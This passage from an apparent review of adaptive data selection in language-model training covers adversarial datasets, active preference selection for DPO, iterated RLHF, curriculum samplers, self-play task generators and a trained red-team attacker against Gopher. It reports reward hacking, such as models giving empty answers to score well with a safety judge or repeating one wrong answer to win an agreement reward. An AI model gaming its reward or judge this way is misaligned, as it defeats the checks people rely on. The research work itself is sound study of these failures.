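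Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in tests that people had written. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, workers tried to fool versions of RoBERTa. Most other models scored at about chance on these rounds, but RoBERTa scored clearly below it. There is less evidence here, because few such datasets exist and only two of the models used to build them were among the 18.

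This bias can look like progress to anyone retraining a model on its own failures. Suppose two versions of a model each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers collect prompts on which the first version fails, the first will fail on all of them and the second on 10%. The second version will appear ten times as safe, although both are equally safe in use.

Real models share many of their weaknesses, so the effect is usually smaller. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa initially did about equally well on ordinary questions (32.5% and 32.7%) and on unfiltered adversarial ones (29.6% and 28.6%). On the questions that had fooled BERT, BERT scored 0% by construction and RoBERTa scored 7.3%. Most of those questions were hard for both models, but the test still made RoBERTa look better than BERT, even though the two had scored about the same on the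 other question sets.

Phang and colleagues advise researchers to test many different models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model that helped build it. Kiela and colleagues recommend having people write examples against several models with different architectures at once. They also recommend testing each new model on the data from every earlier round and on good fixed tests, because people may concentrate on one weakness while the model gets worse at handling another. They acknowledge that several models can still miss a weakness that only a future model will have.

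Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the adversary, the less people agreed on the examples that survived the filter, a problem that using more adversaries would not fix. They saw this in two tasks for which they had the individual labels that five people had given each example. The hardest tests therefore ranked models largely on questions whose answers people dispute, but counted only the majority's answer as correct.

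## Experiments with preference-data loops

Preference data depends on the learner even without active selection. In online DPO, the learner writes the answers that a judge compares, so each update changes the next comparisons. Active preference selection strengthens this dependence, because the learner's scores also determine which pairs the judge sees. Iterated RLHF repeats the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training against it, without using such scores to select pairs. Experiments on active selection have mostly tested whether it beats choosing pairs at random, while those on iterated RLHF have tested whether one round's errors grow or shrink in the next.

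### Selecting by entropy and reward margin

A common selector for online DPO combines entropy and the gap in implicit reward in two stages. The learner writes $M$ answers to each prompt in a batch, and the selector estimates their entropy as

$$H(x)\approx-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta(y^{(m)}|x).$$

The loop keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. From the answers to those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest gap, or margin, in implicit reward and sends them to the judge to label. DPO then updates the learner on those labels.

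The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so this estimate grows with length. An answer of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 has a total of −200, while an answer of 20 tokens averaging −3 has a total of only −60, even though the learner was much less sure of each token. The selector therefore tends to favour prompts that call for long answers, whether or not the learner is unsure what people prefer.

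Muldrew and colleagues proposed this kind of selector for DPO in 2024. They tested it on a 774-million-parameter model that completed film reviews and an 805-million-parameter one that summarised Reddit posts. Each round added 128 labelled pairs, and they repeated every run nine times. They reported that selecting by margin raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. With 256 labels on film reviews, the model trained on margin-selected pairs beat the original 82% of the time, compared with 76% for the model trained on random pairs. With 768 labels, the win rates were 90% and 88%. Adding the entropy stage helped somewhat on film reviews but not consistently on summaries, so they recommended using the margin alone.

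The first batch brought no clear advantage. At that point the learner is identical to its reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the selector can't use the margin to rank pairs. In later batches, the selector found many pairs that the learner confidently ranked the wrong way round, which the method needs to work.

### A comparison with random pairs

In April 2026, Oh and colleagues published a similar comparison with newer models: Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers in the dataset, then trained it for 625 steps of online DPO, with pairs chosen either at random or by the two-stage selector.

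The judges ranged widely in quality. DeBERTa, a small and older reward model, was the deliberately weak judge. Skywork was a strong reward model with eight billion parameters, Beaver was a reward model built for safety, and the other three judges were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. Oh and colleagues used the same judge to supply the labels and to measure the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the fine-tuned starting model's answer, so 50% means no improvement. As a separate check, they measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

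They tested 27 combinations of goal, judge and model. Random selection gave the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10, although many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The table shows eight of the combinations, with win rates in per cent and accuracy changes in percentage points. UltraFeedback is the dataset of general instructions.

| Goal and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
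|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 | 72.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
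| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6 | 61.5 | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Active selection did not beat random selection even with better judges. When the three GPT-5 models judged Qwen2.5-7B on general instructions, random pairs produced win rates of 53% to 58%. Active selection produced 49% to 52%, so the model barely improved on its starting point. Oh and colleagues suspect that modern models need so little steering that almost any sample of their own answers is informative enough.

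Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. How much this matters depends on the price of labels. Muldrew and colleagues assumed that labels cost more than computation, and three extra minutes on one processor may well cost less than a batch of human judgments. The extra time is harder to justify when another model supplies the labels.

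### High win rates from damaged models

Under the weak DeBERTa judge, Oh and colleagues report win rates often above 90% alongside accuracy losses of more than ten points. The averages in their tables show a less extreme contrast. With random pairs, Qwen3-1.7B won 98% of harmlessness comparisons while losing 5 points of accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points, but its win rate averaged only 74%, with a standard deviation of 39 points over three runs, so at least one run must also have had a low win rate.

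The problem is clearer in the outputs. When asked what naphthalene does, the Llama model trained against DeBERTa responded with a remark about an election. In a Gemma-2B run judged by Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 steps and to 4 after 300. By step 500, the model returned an empty answer to all 16 test prompts, and its win rate had risen above 70%. An empty answer contains nothing harmful, so a judge focused on safety can score it above a real one. This over-optimisation against the judge also happened with random pairs.

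Active selection succeeded most clearly in this setting. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost 10 to 12 points of accuracy on average with random pairs under Beaver and DeBERTa, but almost none with active selection. Active selection also prevented most of Llama's loss under DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues conclude that it may reduce variation between runs in fragile settings, but they consider the benefit too small to justify the extra time.

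Even that benefit is uncertain. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with active selection. Both methods failed in two of these combinations. The standard deviations were 14 to 19 points, which suggests that typically one run in three collapsed while the others were fine. With so few runs, the difference between six and three could easily be chance. Most of the failures on general instructions occurred under Skywork, the strong reward model, so a better reward model doesn't always prevent them.

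These results count against choosing pairs by entropy and margin in models of up to seven billion parameters. Other rules may do better.

### The case for selection

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts by how much the answers to them differ in quality. Let $p(x;y_i,y_j)$ be the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer $y_i$ to answer $y_j$. The preference variance of a prompt is the variance of this probability over pairs of answers that the model might write:

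$$\text{PVar}[x]=\text{Var}_{y_i,y_j\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[p(x;y_i,y_j)\big].$$

The average of $p$ is always one half, because swapping the two answers turns $p$ into $1-p$. The variance therefore lies between 0 and 0.25. The question "Are you an AI assistant?" produces near-identical answers and so a low variance. A request for help with hacking a computer may produce both refusals and instructions, which gives a high variance.

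Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO update for a prompt is at most a constant times $\text{PVar}[x]^{1/3}$, where the variance is computed from the learner's own implicit rewards. But in their proof, both answers are sampled from the learner, and the judge's preference between them is not used. At the start of DPO, all implicit rewards are zero, so the variance is zero and the bound implies no update. A real labelled pair does produce an update, with a weight of one half. The theorem is therefore better as a motivation for the method than as an explanation of why it works, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

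In those experiments, a separate reward model scored five answers to each prompt before training began. Guo and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on different halves of two datasets. Models trained on the half with the highest variance outscored those trained on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, measured by win rate corrected for answer length, and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on Arena-Hard, a more difficult benchmark. The standard error of each score was 1 to 2 points, so most of the individual differences could be noise, but the high-variance half scored higher in all eight comparisons.

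They also trained the Llama model on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance, using the dataset's original labels. It reached a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for training on the full dataset. A well-chosen tenth can therefore be enough, but without a random tenth for comparison, it's unclear how much of the result came from the selection method and how much from the other 90% adding little.

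*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a larger saving in data from choosing which answers to compare. Its system keeps a running estimate of each possible answer's quality, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, and asks for labels on pairs with a large predicted gap. It matched or beat earlier methods with one-sixth of the data. Guo and colleagues also found that preference variance was a better guide than the largest reward gap in all six comparisons. The two results don't conflict, because Guo and colleagues used the gap to choose prompts, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses it to choose answers to a given prompt.

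### Optimal design and near-ties

Another line of work starts from optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements that make an estimate as precise as possible on a fixed budget. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that its standard criteria don't suit preference learning. These criteria favour pairs whose reward difference is poorly known, even when it is already clear which answer is better.

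Suppose a reward model estimates the difference for one pair as $2\pm1$ and for another as $0.1\pm0.3$. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the better answer is known. The second range includes zero. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

$$w(z)-|z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where $z$ describes the pair in numbers, $z^\top\hat\theta$ is its estimated reward difference and $w(z)$ is the margin of error. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.2, so the second gets the label.

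In theory, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a standard criterion. One example has $d$ unrelated pairs, where one is a near-tie with a reward difference of $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. A standard criterion samples all the pairs about equally and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to rank every pair correctly. The greedy rule needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

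Zhao and Jun prove that a more elaborate algorithm ranks all the pairs correctly with high probability. The proof can't use the labels that guided the selection, because its error bounds require that the choice of pairs not depend on the labels received. The algorithm therefore collects fresh labels for the same pairs at the end and fits the final reward model only to those. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the chosen features and that no pair is exactly tied.

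On real human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, the greedy rule produced more accurate reward models than random sampling and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. The reward model was a linear layer on a frozen two-billion-parameter language model. Zhao and Jun also used it to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated its choices above those of every alternative on average, though some confidence intervals included zero.

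Selecting pairs only by the smallest estimated difference is riskier. In one simulation, 40 of 100 pairs were near-ties that all depended on the same direction in the feature space. This method used most of the labels on that direction, left the reward model uncertain about many easy pairs, and did much worse than random sampling. The greedy rule avoids this because it includes a margin of error, which stays wide for pairs the selector has neglected.

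A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model, and Zhao and Jun don't establish a link between the two. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) addresses this gap by choosing pairs according to how well the model trained on them is expected to perform. It chooses them before any labels arrive, so the learner's progress can't influence the selection.

### Why the results differ

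These papers use the same words for very different selectors. Muldrew and colleagues select pairs with the widest margin, while Zhao and Jun select mostly near-ties. *CoAct* (2026) uses the method of Muldrew and colleagues as a baseline but describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty, the reverse of the original rule. Both rules can make sense, because a confident mistake produces the largest DPO update, while a label for a near-tie helps most when the goal is to rank every pair correctly.

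Guo and colleagues took their scores from a separate reward model and selected data only once, so there was no loop in which errors could build up. Oh and colleagues instead used the learner's own implicit rewards, which earlier selections had already shaped.

The number of labels probably matters too. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768, when a few well-chosen pairs could still make a difference, while Oh and colleagues used about 10,000. On film reviews, the advantage of selecting by margin shrank from six points with 256 labels to two with 768. But on summaries it grew from one point with 256 labels to four with 512, so having few labels is at best part of the explanation.

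The two groups also retrained their models differently, and neither isolated the effect of this difference. After every batch, Muldrew and colleagues retrained the original model on all the labels collected so far, while Oh and colleagues continued training the current model. Research on iterated RLHF suggests that this choice can matter a great deal.

### Four rounds of RLHF

During reinforcement learning, the model's answers drift away from those its reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a result of this distribution shift, and shows that even unlimited data from the original model may not lead to the best policy. Iterated RLHF addresses the shift by collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers and refitting the reward model.

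Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this works over four rounds. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of seven billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The learner had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million. In each round, the gold model compared answers to 1,000 prompts, and the learner then trained for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations eight times.

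Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the learner had moved far from its starting point (a KL divergence of about 200), even though training was still pushing the learner towards higher reward. By the fourth round, learners that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score at that distance. The gap between the learned reward and the gold score narrowed but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round.

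Wolf and colleagues found that pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using a fixed-size sample drawn across the rounds or using only the newest labels. Part of the pool's advantage comes from having four times as much data by the last round. But the other two methods also did much better than in the first round, although their training sets did not grow, so the source of the labels must matter as well as their number.

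Combining old and new reward models did not work as well as pooling. Averaging their scores or parameters worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or using the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round.

The choice of starting point had more serious consequences. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option, although it discarded any useful progress the learner had made. When each round continued from the last learner, over-optimisation in the second round was permanent, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then the learner's answers had become much less varied, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a point between the old and new learners led to steady improvement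 on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

### How fresh labels correct a loop, and when they don't

Fresh labels can correct a loop because reinforcement learning seeks out answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a learner can write in three styles, with true values and initial estimates as in this invented example:

| Style | True value | Reward model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.6 |
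| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Blunt | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The learner switches to the flattering style, so the next round of comparisons contains many flattering answers. The judge marks them down, the estimate falls to 0.5, and the learner switches to the plain style. The loop has corrected an error that might have gone undetected in a fixed dataset with few flattering answers.

But the learner now stays with the plain style. It rarely writes a blunt answer, so the judge has little chance to correct the low estimate. The loop therefore collects more labels for overrated answers than for underrated ones, much as the confident classifier in Dasgupta and Hsu's example never requested labels for the group it had misclassified. Restarting from the original model helps because that model still writes in all three styles. Including some of its answers in every comparison also helps.

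The reward model must also keep training on earlier corrections. If it trains only on the newest answers, none of which now contain flattery, its reward estimate for flattery can drift up again. Pooling old and new labels prevents this, much as training on old generated samples stabilized the discriminator in GAN experiments.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterated RLHF*, show how the loop can fail when these conditions are missing. They point out that the learner's answers affect the reward model's next update, and that standard training ignores this effect. In a simplified form, accounting for it changes the reward for an answer $y$ to

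$$r_\phi(y)-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\|^2,$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model with parameters $\phi$, $U$ is the true value and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The extra term penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones, most strongly where a new label would change the score a lot.

In a small simulation with a known true value, the standard learner first approached the best answer and then drifted away from it, while the corrected learner reached it. The reward model trained on a buffer of only 50 recent samples, and the learner never restarted. Failure was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and larger reward models helped considerably. This matches the theory of misspecified models, in which selected data does lasting harm to a learner that can't represent the true values.

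The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a correction for 500 iterations and compared its answers on 817 questions with those of a model trained the standard way. The corrected model won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but its correction used the judge's true preferences, which wouldn't be available in practice. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won 55%, and 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties.

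The word "collapse" also overstates the tension with Wolf and colleagues. Their most successful loop kept every label and restarted the learner each round, while the simulation that failed did neither. Even so, Wolf and colleagues don't expect guaranteed convergence. A reward model is stable if training against it produces answers that, once labelled, lead back to the same reward model. Repeated retraining is sure to reach such a point only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the answers. With their KL weight of $\beta=10^{-4}$, raising one answer's reward by 0.001 multiplies its odds at the optimum by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

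Retraining also needs information from outside the loop. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a test of continually updating the reward model on labels from its original version. This worked only slightly better than not updating it, since such labels mostly repeat what the reward model already encodes.

A flawed judge limits the correction in the same way. The gold judge in the four-round experiment was right by definition, so each new label moved the reward model towards the truth. Beaver also labelled fresh answers throughout Gemma's training, but its labels led the model to give no answer at all. More rounds with the same judge would not have helped, because the error was in the labels.

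## Experiments with curriculum samplers

Researchers have mostly tested curriculum samplers on tasks that a program can check. The judge is therefore usually right, which makes the effect of selection easier to isolate. But the tasks are solving mathematics problems, writing proofs, driving simulated cars and operating software, so the results bear on alignment only indirectly.

### Groups that give no gradient

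GRPO gets no gradient from a group of answers that all succeed or all fail, so many developers drop such groups. In dynamic sampling, a popular version of this filter, they keep drawing prompts until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures.

The filter can't tell an impossible prompt from a hard one that happened to fail eight times, as a prompt with a 10% success rate does about 43% of the time. If $s$ is the success rate and $n$ the group size, it keeps a prompt with probability

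$$1-s^n-(1-s)^n.$$

With groups of eight, a prompt has a 99% chance of passing the filter when the learner succeeds half the time, 57% at a success rate of 10%, and 15% at 2%. Even if developers draw prompts at random, the ratio of medium-difficulty prompts to those with a 2% success rate is therefore nearly seven times as high after filtering as in the original pool.

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the missing signal can be recovered by sampling more answers. The paper's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems on a single attempt, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. In the most successful version of the method, the learner answers each prompt in rounds until it has produced enough correct and enough incorrect answers, or 32 answers in total. A prompt with success rate $s$ takes $1/s$ attempts on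 average for a first success, so hard prompts automatically receive more attempts. The update then uses only four answers per prompt, half of them correct where possible, and compares them with the success rate over all the attempts.

On four mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.3% with ordinary groups of four answers, 45.9% with dynamic sampling and 47.6% with the adaptive method. The adaptive method generated about as many answers as groups of eight to ten, so groups of eight, which averaged 46.1%, are a fairer baseline. Groups of 16 reached 47.3%. With the adaptive method, three other models gained 1.1 to 1.3 points over groups of four. Its training steps took 2.8 times as long as those with groups of four for the smallest model and 1.6 times as long for a seven-billion-parameter one.

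These gains may understate how much the method can help with hard prompts. Before training, Xiong and colleagues removed every problem that the original model failed in all 16 attempts. A problem that the model solved 5% of the time had a 44% chance of being removed, so the filter discarded some hard problems by chance.

### Difficulty estimates that go out of date

A sampler can avoid generating useless groups by predicting which prompts will give mixed results, but training on the prompts it selects makes those predictions out of date. Suppose it estimates that the learner solves certain geometry problems half the time, and so selects many of them. The learner improves to 90% and also gets better at similar problems it hasn't practised, so the estimates for all these problems are now too low. Estimates for problems the sampler hasn't selected recently may also be wrong, because they describe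 an earlier version of the learner.

McKenzie and colleagues built a sampler that discounts old evidence when a new result is surprising. It tracks the expected learning signal $\mu$ of each prompt, a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a weight $\lambda$ for past evidence. In simplified form, a new observation $y$ changes the estimate as follows:

$$\lambda'=\lambda\,e^{-(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}, \qquad \mu\leftarrow\frac{\lambda'\mu+y}{\lambda'+1}.$$

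With $\mu=0.8$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\lambda=4$, an observation of 0.75 moves the estimate only to 0.79, while an observation of 0.6 moves it to 0.61. The sampler's uncertainty also rises for prompts it hasn't tried for a while, which makes it more likely to select them again. It groups prompts that have similar internal representations in the learner, so a result on one prompt also affects how often the sampler selects related ones.

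McKenzie and colleagues compared samplers on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using Qwen models of four and eight billion parameters. The adaptive samplers produced roughly 40% more mixed groups than uniform sampling, and the models improved faster on the training problems. On held-out tests of the larger model, however, no sampler did best on every test. Dynamic sampling, which trains only on mixed groups, did poorly on Chinese mathematics problems and on science questions. McKenzie and colleagues suspect the cause is its implementation, which fills each batch with the first mixed groups to arrive and skips the rest. This can remove uncommon types of problem from an unbalanced dataset. Their own sampler gave the model more practice on uncommon types and did well on the science questions, but it did worse on several standard mathematics tests.

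### Keeping the true odds in games and driving

Researchers using a simulator can set the target distribution themselves and measure how a curriculum changes it. Jiang and colleagues did this with a sampler that replays situations where the learner seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score.

In the first test, the learner crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the learner cannot tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and worth 3 points, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and worth 10. Always choosing the banana earns an average of 3 points, compared with 2.1 for the apple. If a curriculum makes the apple correct more than 77% of the time, the apple becomes the better choice.

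The uncorrected curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually correct and scored worst of the methods tested. Random sampling levelled off at about 1 point because the learner struggled to get through the rooms. Simple grounding scored best. It let the curriculum choose the rooms but made each fruit correct at its true frequency.

SAMPLR uses a second simulator for icy roads, where simple grounding would lose the extra practice on ice. At each step, this simulator copies the car's physical state and redraws the hidden ice according to its true frequency, given everything the car has experienced so far. The car takes its chosen action there, and the learner trains on the result.

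The researchers then tested the cars on Formula 1 tracks that hadn't appeared in training. In the true mix, about 6% of track sections are icy on average. The table gives mean scores over ten runs, with standard errors.

| Ice on the track | Random sampling | Uncorrected curriculum | Simple grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mix | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
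| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |

The uncorrected curriculum scored 12% below SAMPLR on the true mix and 78% below it with 40% ice. It also scored below random sampling on the true mix, but that difference could be noise. Simple grounding matched SAMPLR on the true mix, so the second simulator helped only in conditions that are rare in use.

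SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state, and it needs the true frequency of whatever the learner can't observe. To apply it to refusals, developers would have to know how often people who send an ambiguous request mean harm.

### Directing practice at weaknesses

More recent experiments with language-model agents show that an adaptive curriculum can beat simpler alternatives. In *DeliveryGym*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to work as a courier in simulated cities. After every 200 shifts, they tested it on obeying traffic lights, getting around obstacles and coordinating several orders. The sampler then devoted 70% of training groups to these skills, favoring the weaker ones, and drew the rest from the original mix of tasks.

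After 100 updates, the model earned 18% more on separate evaluation shifts than a model trained with uniform sampling. It earned 10% more than one whose curriculum stayed fixed on its initial weaknesses, and 14% more than one whose curriculum picked a new target at random each time. These figures imply that the fixed curriculum beat uniform sampling by about 7%, so more than half the gain came from updating the targets as the model improved.

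Scores on the three skills were 16 to 26 percentage points higher than with uniform sampling. These scores are weaker evidence than the earnings, because the sampler chose its targets using the same small set of test situations that produced the scores, and the model may have overfit to them.

The range of available tasks also made a large difference. With the number of training shifts held constant, expanding the pool from 200 to 144,000 task configurations in one city raised earnings by 47%, and training in eight cities instead of one raised them by 61%. In this environment, broadening the task pool helped more than improving how the curriculum sampled from it.

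The reserved 30% guards against distribution distortion by keeping every kind of task at no less than 30% of its original frequency. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) uses a similar safeguard for an agent that operates desktop software. A base share of each batch follows the original mix of applications. The rest goes to applications on which the agent's recent success rate is well below its overall average, up to a cap for each application. The sampler excludes applications whose environments often malfunction, since crashes could otherwise look like weaknesses of the agent. If it finds no reliable evidence of a weakness, or runs out of suitable tasks, it returns the unused budget to the base share.

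This preserves the mix of tasks in the training collection, which may differ from the mix in actual use. *UI-Mate* notes that short tasks in a single application are easy to produce and tend to accumulate, while long tasks across several applications remain scarce. It therefore rebalances the collection separately, before the sampler chooses from it.

### Models that write their own exercises

If the selector also writes the tasks, there may be no original mix to return to. In these systems, the selector is a model that invents problems for the learner to solve. The selector's reward is usually highest for problems that the learner solves only some of the time.

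Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that such a loop can stall almost immediately. They ran five rounds of R-Zero, a system for mathematics in which the selector's reward depends on how much the learner's answers disagree. Most of the narrowing in the selector's problems happened between the first and second rounds. By the last round, only 6.4% of the eight-billion-parameter selector's problems fell in the intended range, where 30% to 70% of the learner's answers agree. Most of the others were too easy. The learner averaged 39.4% on six mathematics tests, barely above its 38.9% before training.

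R-Zero penalised similarly worded problems in the same batch, but the range of problems still narrowed while standard measures of repeated wording stayed flat. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) explains that targeting a level of difficulty creates no pressure to cover different kinds of problem. Mishra sorted mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning and rewarded the selector more for groups it had rarely visited. This raised accuracy by about four points over R-Zero on each of two tests.

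Dineen and colleagues instead blocked a random quarter of the selector's vocabulary in each batch, which prevented it from reusing fixed phrasings. The share of problems in the intended range rose to 17.6%, and the learner's average rose to 43.8%. They also trained a fresh model on each version's problems, using only those whose answers an outside model had confirmed. The model trained on the more varied problems scored 41.3% and the other scored 38.2%, so the improvement came at least partly from the problems themselves. With four-billion-parameter models, however, the same blocking lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%.

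A selector can also drift towards problems whose difficulty isn't useful for training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) tried to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. For each unproved theorem, a selector wrote a related, easier one. When the selector's reward depended only on the learner's success rate, over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions that strung alternatives together with "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions were also nearly ten times as long.

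Bailey and colleagues added a third model to score each problem for relevance and clarity. The selector then produced fewer solvable problems, but the learner solved more of the target theorems. Curves fitted to the results predict that the learner would eventually solve 67.1% of them, compared with 65.5% without the third model. This gap is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the fits, and both versions clearly beat training on the target theorems alone. A selector that never saw the target theorems brought no improvement, and once a selector stopped training, it soon ran out of problems that could challenge the learner. The scoring instructions depended on human judgement, because the researchers had read problems from a trial run and told the model which flaws to penalise.

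The most severe failure occurred when the loop accepted badly defined tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model write short Python programs and predict their output. A filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter, but fell below 1% without it under every reward they tried.

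In some of these runs, the learner earned more reward when its 16 answers to a problem agreed. Without the filter, it learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned nearly the maximum reward. In other runs, the learner earned reward only for matching the program's actual output. Those runs failed because the selector wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a small programming language in which every program has exactly one output, rewarding agreement still lowered accuracy, but rewarding correct answers left it roughly unchanged.

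Using the agreement reward, Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the invalid programs through the filter. Accuracy was 67% with none admitted, 65% with 20% admitted and 0.4% with 40% admitted. At 40%, the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the failure. The filter prevented collapse but not stagnation, and late in training fewer than 1% of the selector's proposals entered the training pool.

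### From reasoning tasks to alignment

None of these results concern harmful answers or over-refusal. The closest is the courier's record at traffic lights. But the arithmetic of uniform groups also applies to safety training, where it creates an additional problem. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 1% of the time. Eight sampled answers will all be safe 92% of the time, so a filter that removes uniform groups will usually drop the request, and a sampler that aims for a 50% success rate will hardly ever choose it. A mathematics task with a 99% success rate is nearly finished, but a model that answers safely 99% of the time would still give about 10,000 harmful answers to a million requests. Sampling up to 32 answers, as Xiong and colleagues do, would find a harmful one only 28% of the time.

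Difficulty is harder to define without an automatic checker. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that in open-ended domains a selector can't estimate what the learner is ready for, so its tasks may swing between trivial and too hard. The selector may also favour clean, familiar tasks and neglect rare ones. Developers can run a program twice to check whether its output is stable, but they have no comparable test for whether a request is harmful. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which an isolated society of self-training agents gradually lost its safety alignment.

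## Experiments that train an attacker against a fixed model

Several groups have trained a language-model attacker against a frozen target to test how far the range of its attacks narrows. Some then trained the target on the successful attacks to see whether it became safer.

### One word in most of the questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which one copy of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, acted as a chatbot and another acted as the attacker. The attacker wrote questions to open a conversation, and a classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply.

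Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Its loss was

$$\alpha\,\text{KL}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{RL}},$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ rewards offensive replies and the KL term penalises drift from the fine-tuned attacker. They tried three values of $\alpha$. The table also gives self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a question shares with the most similar of 1,000 others, so a higher number means more repetition. The last row is for questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

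| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned attacker | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
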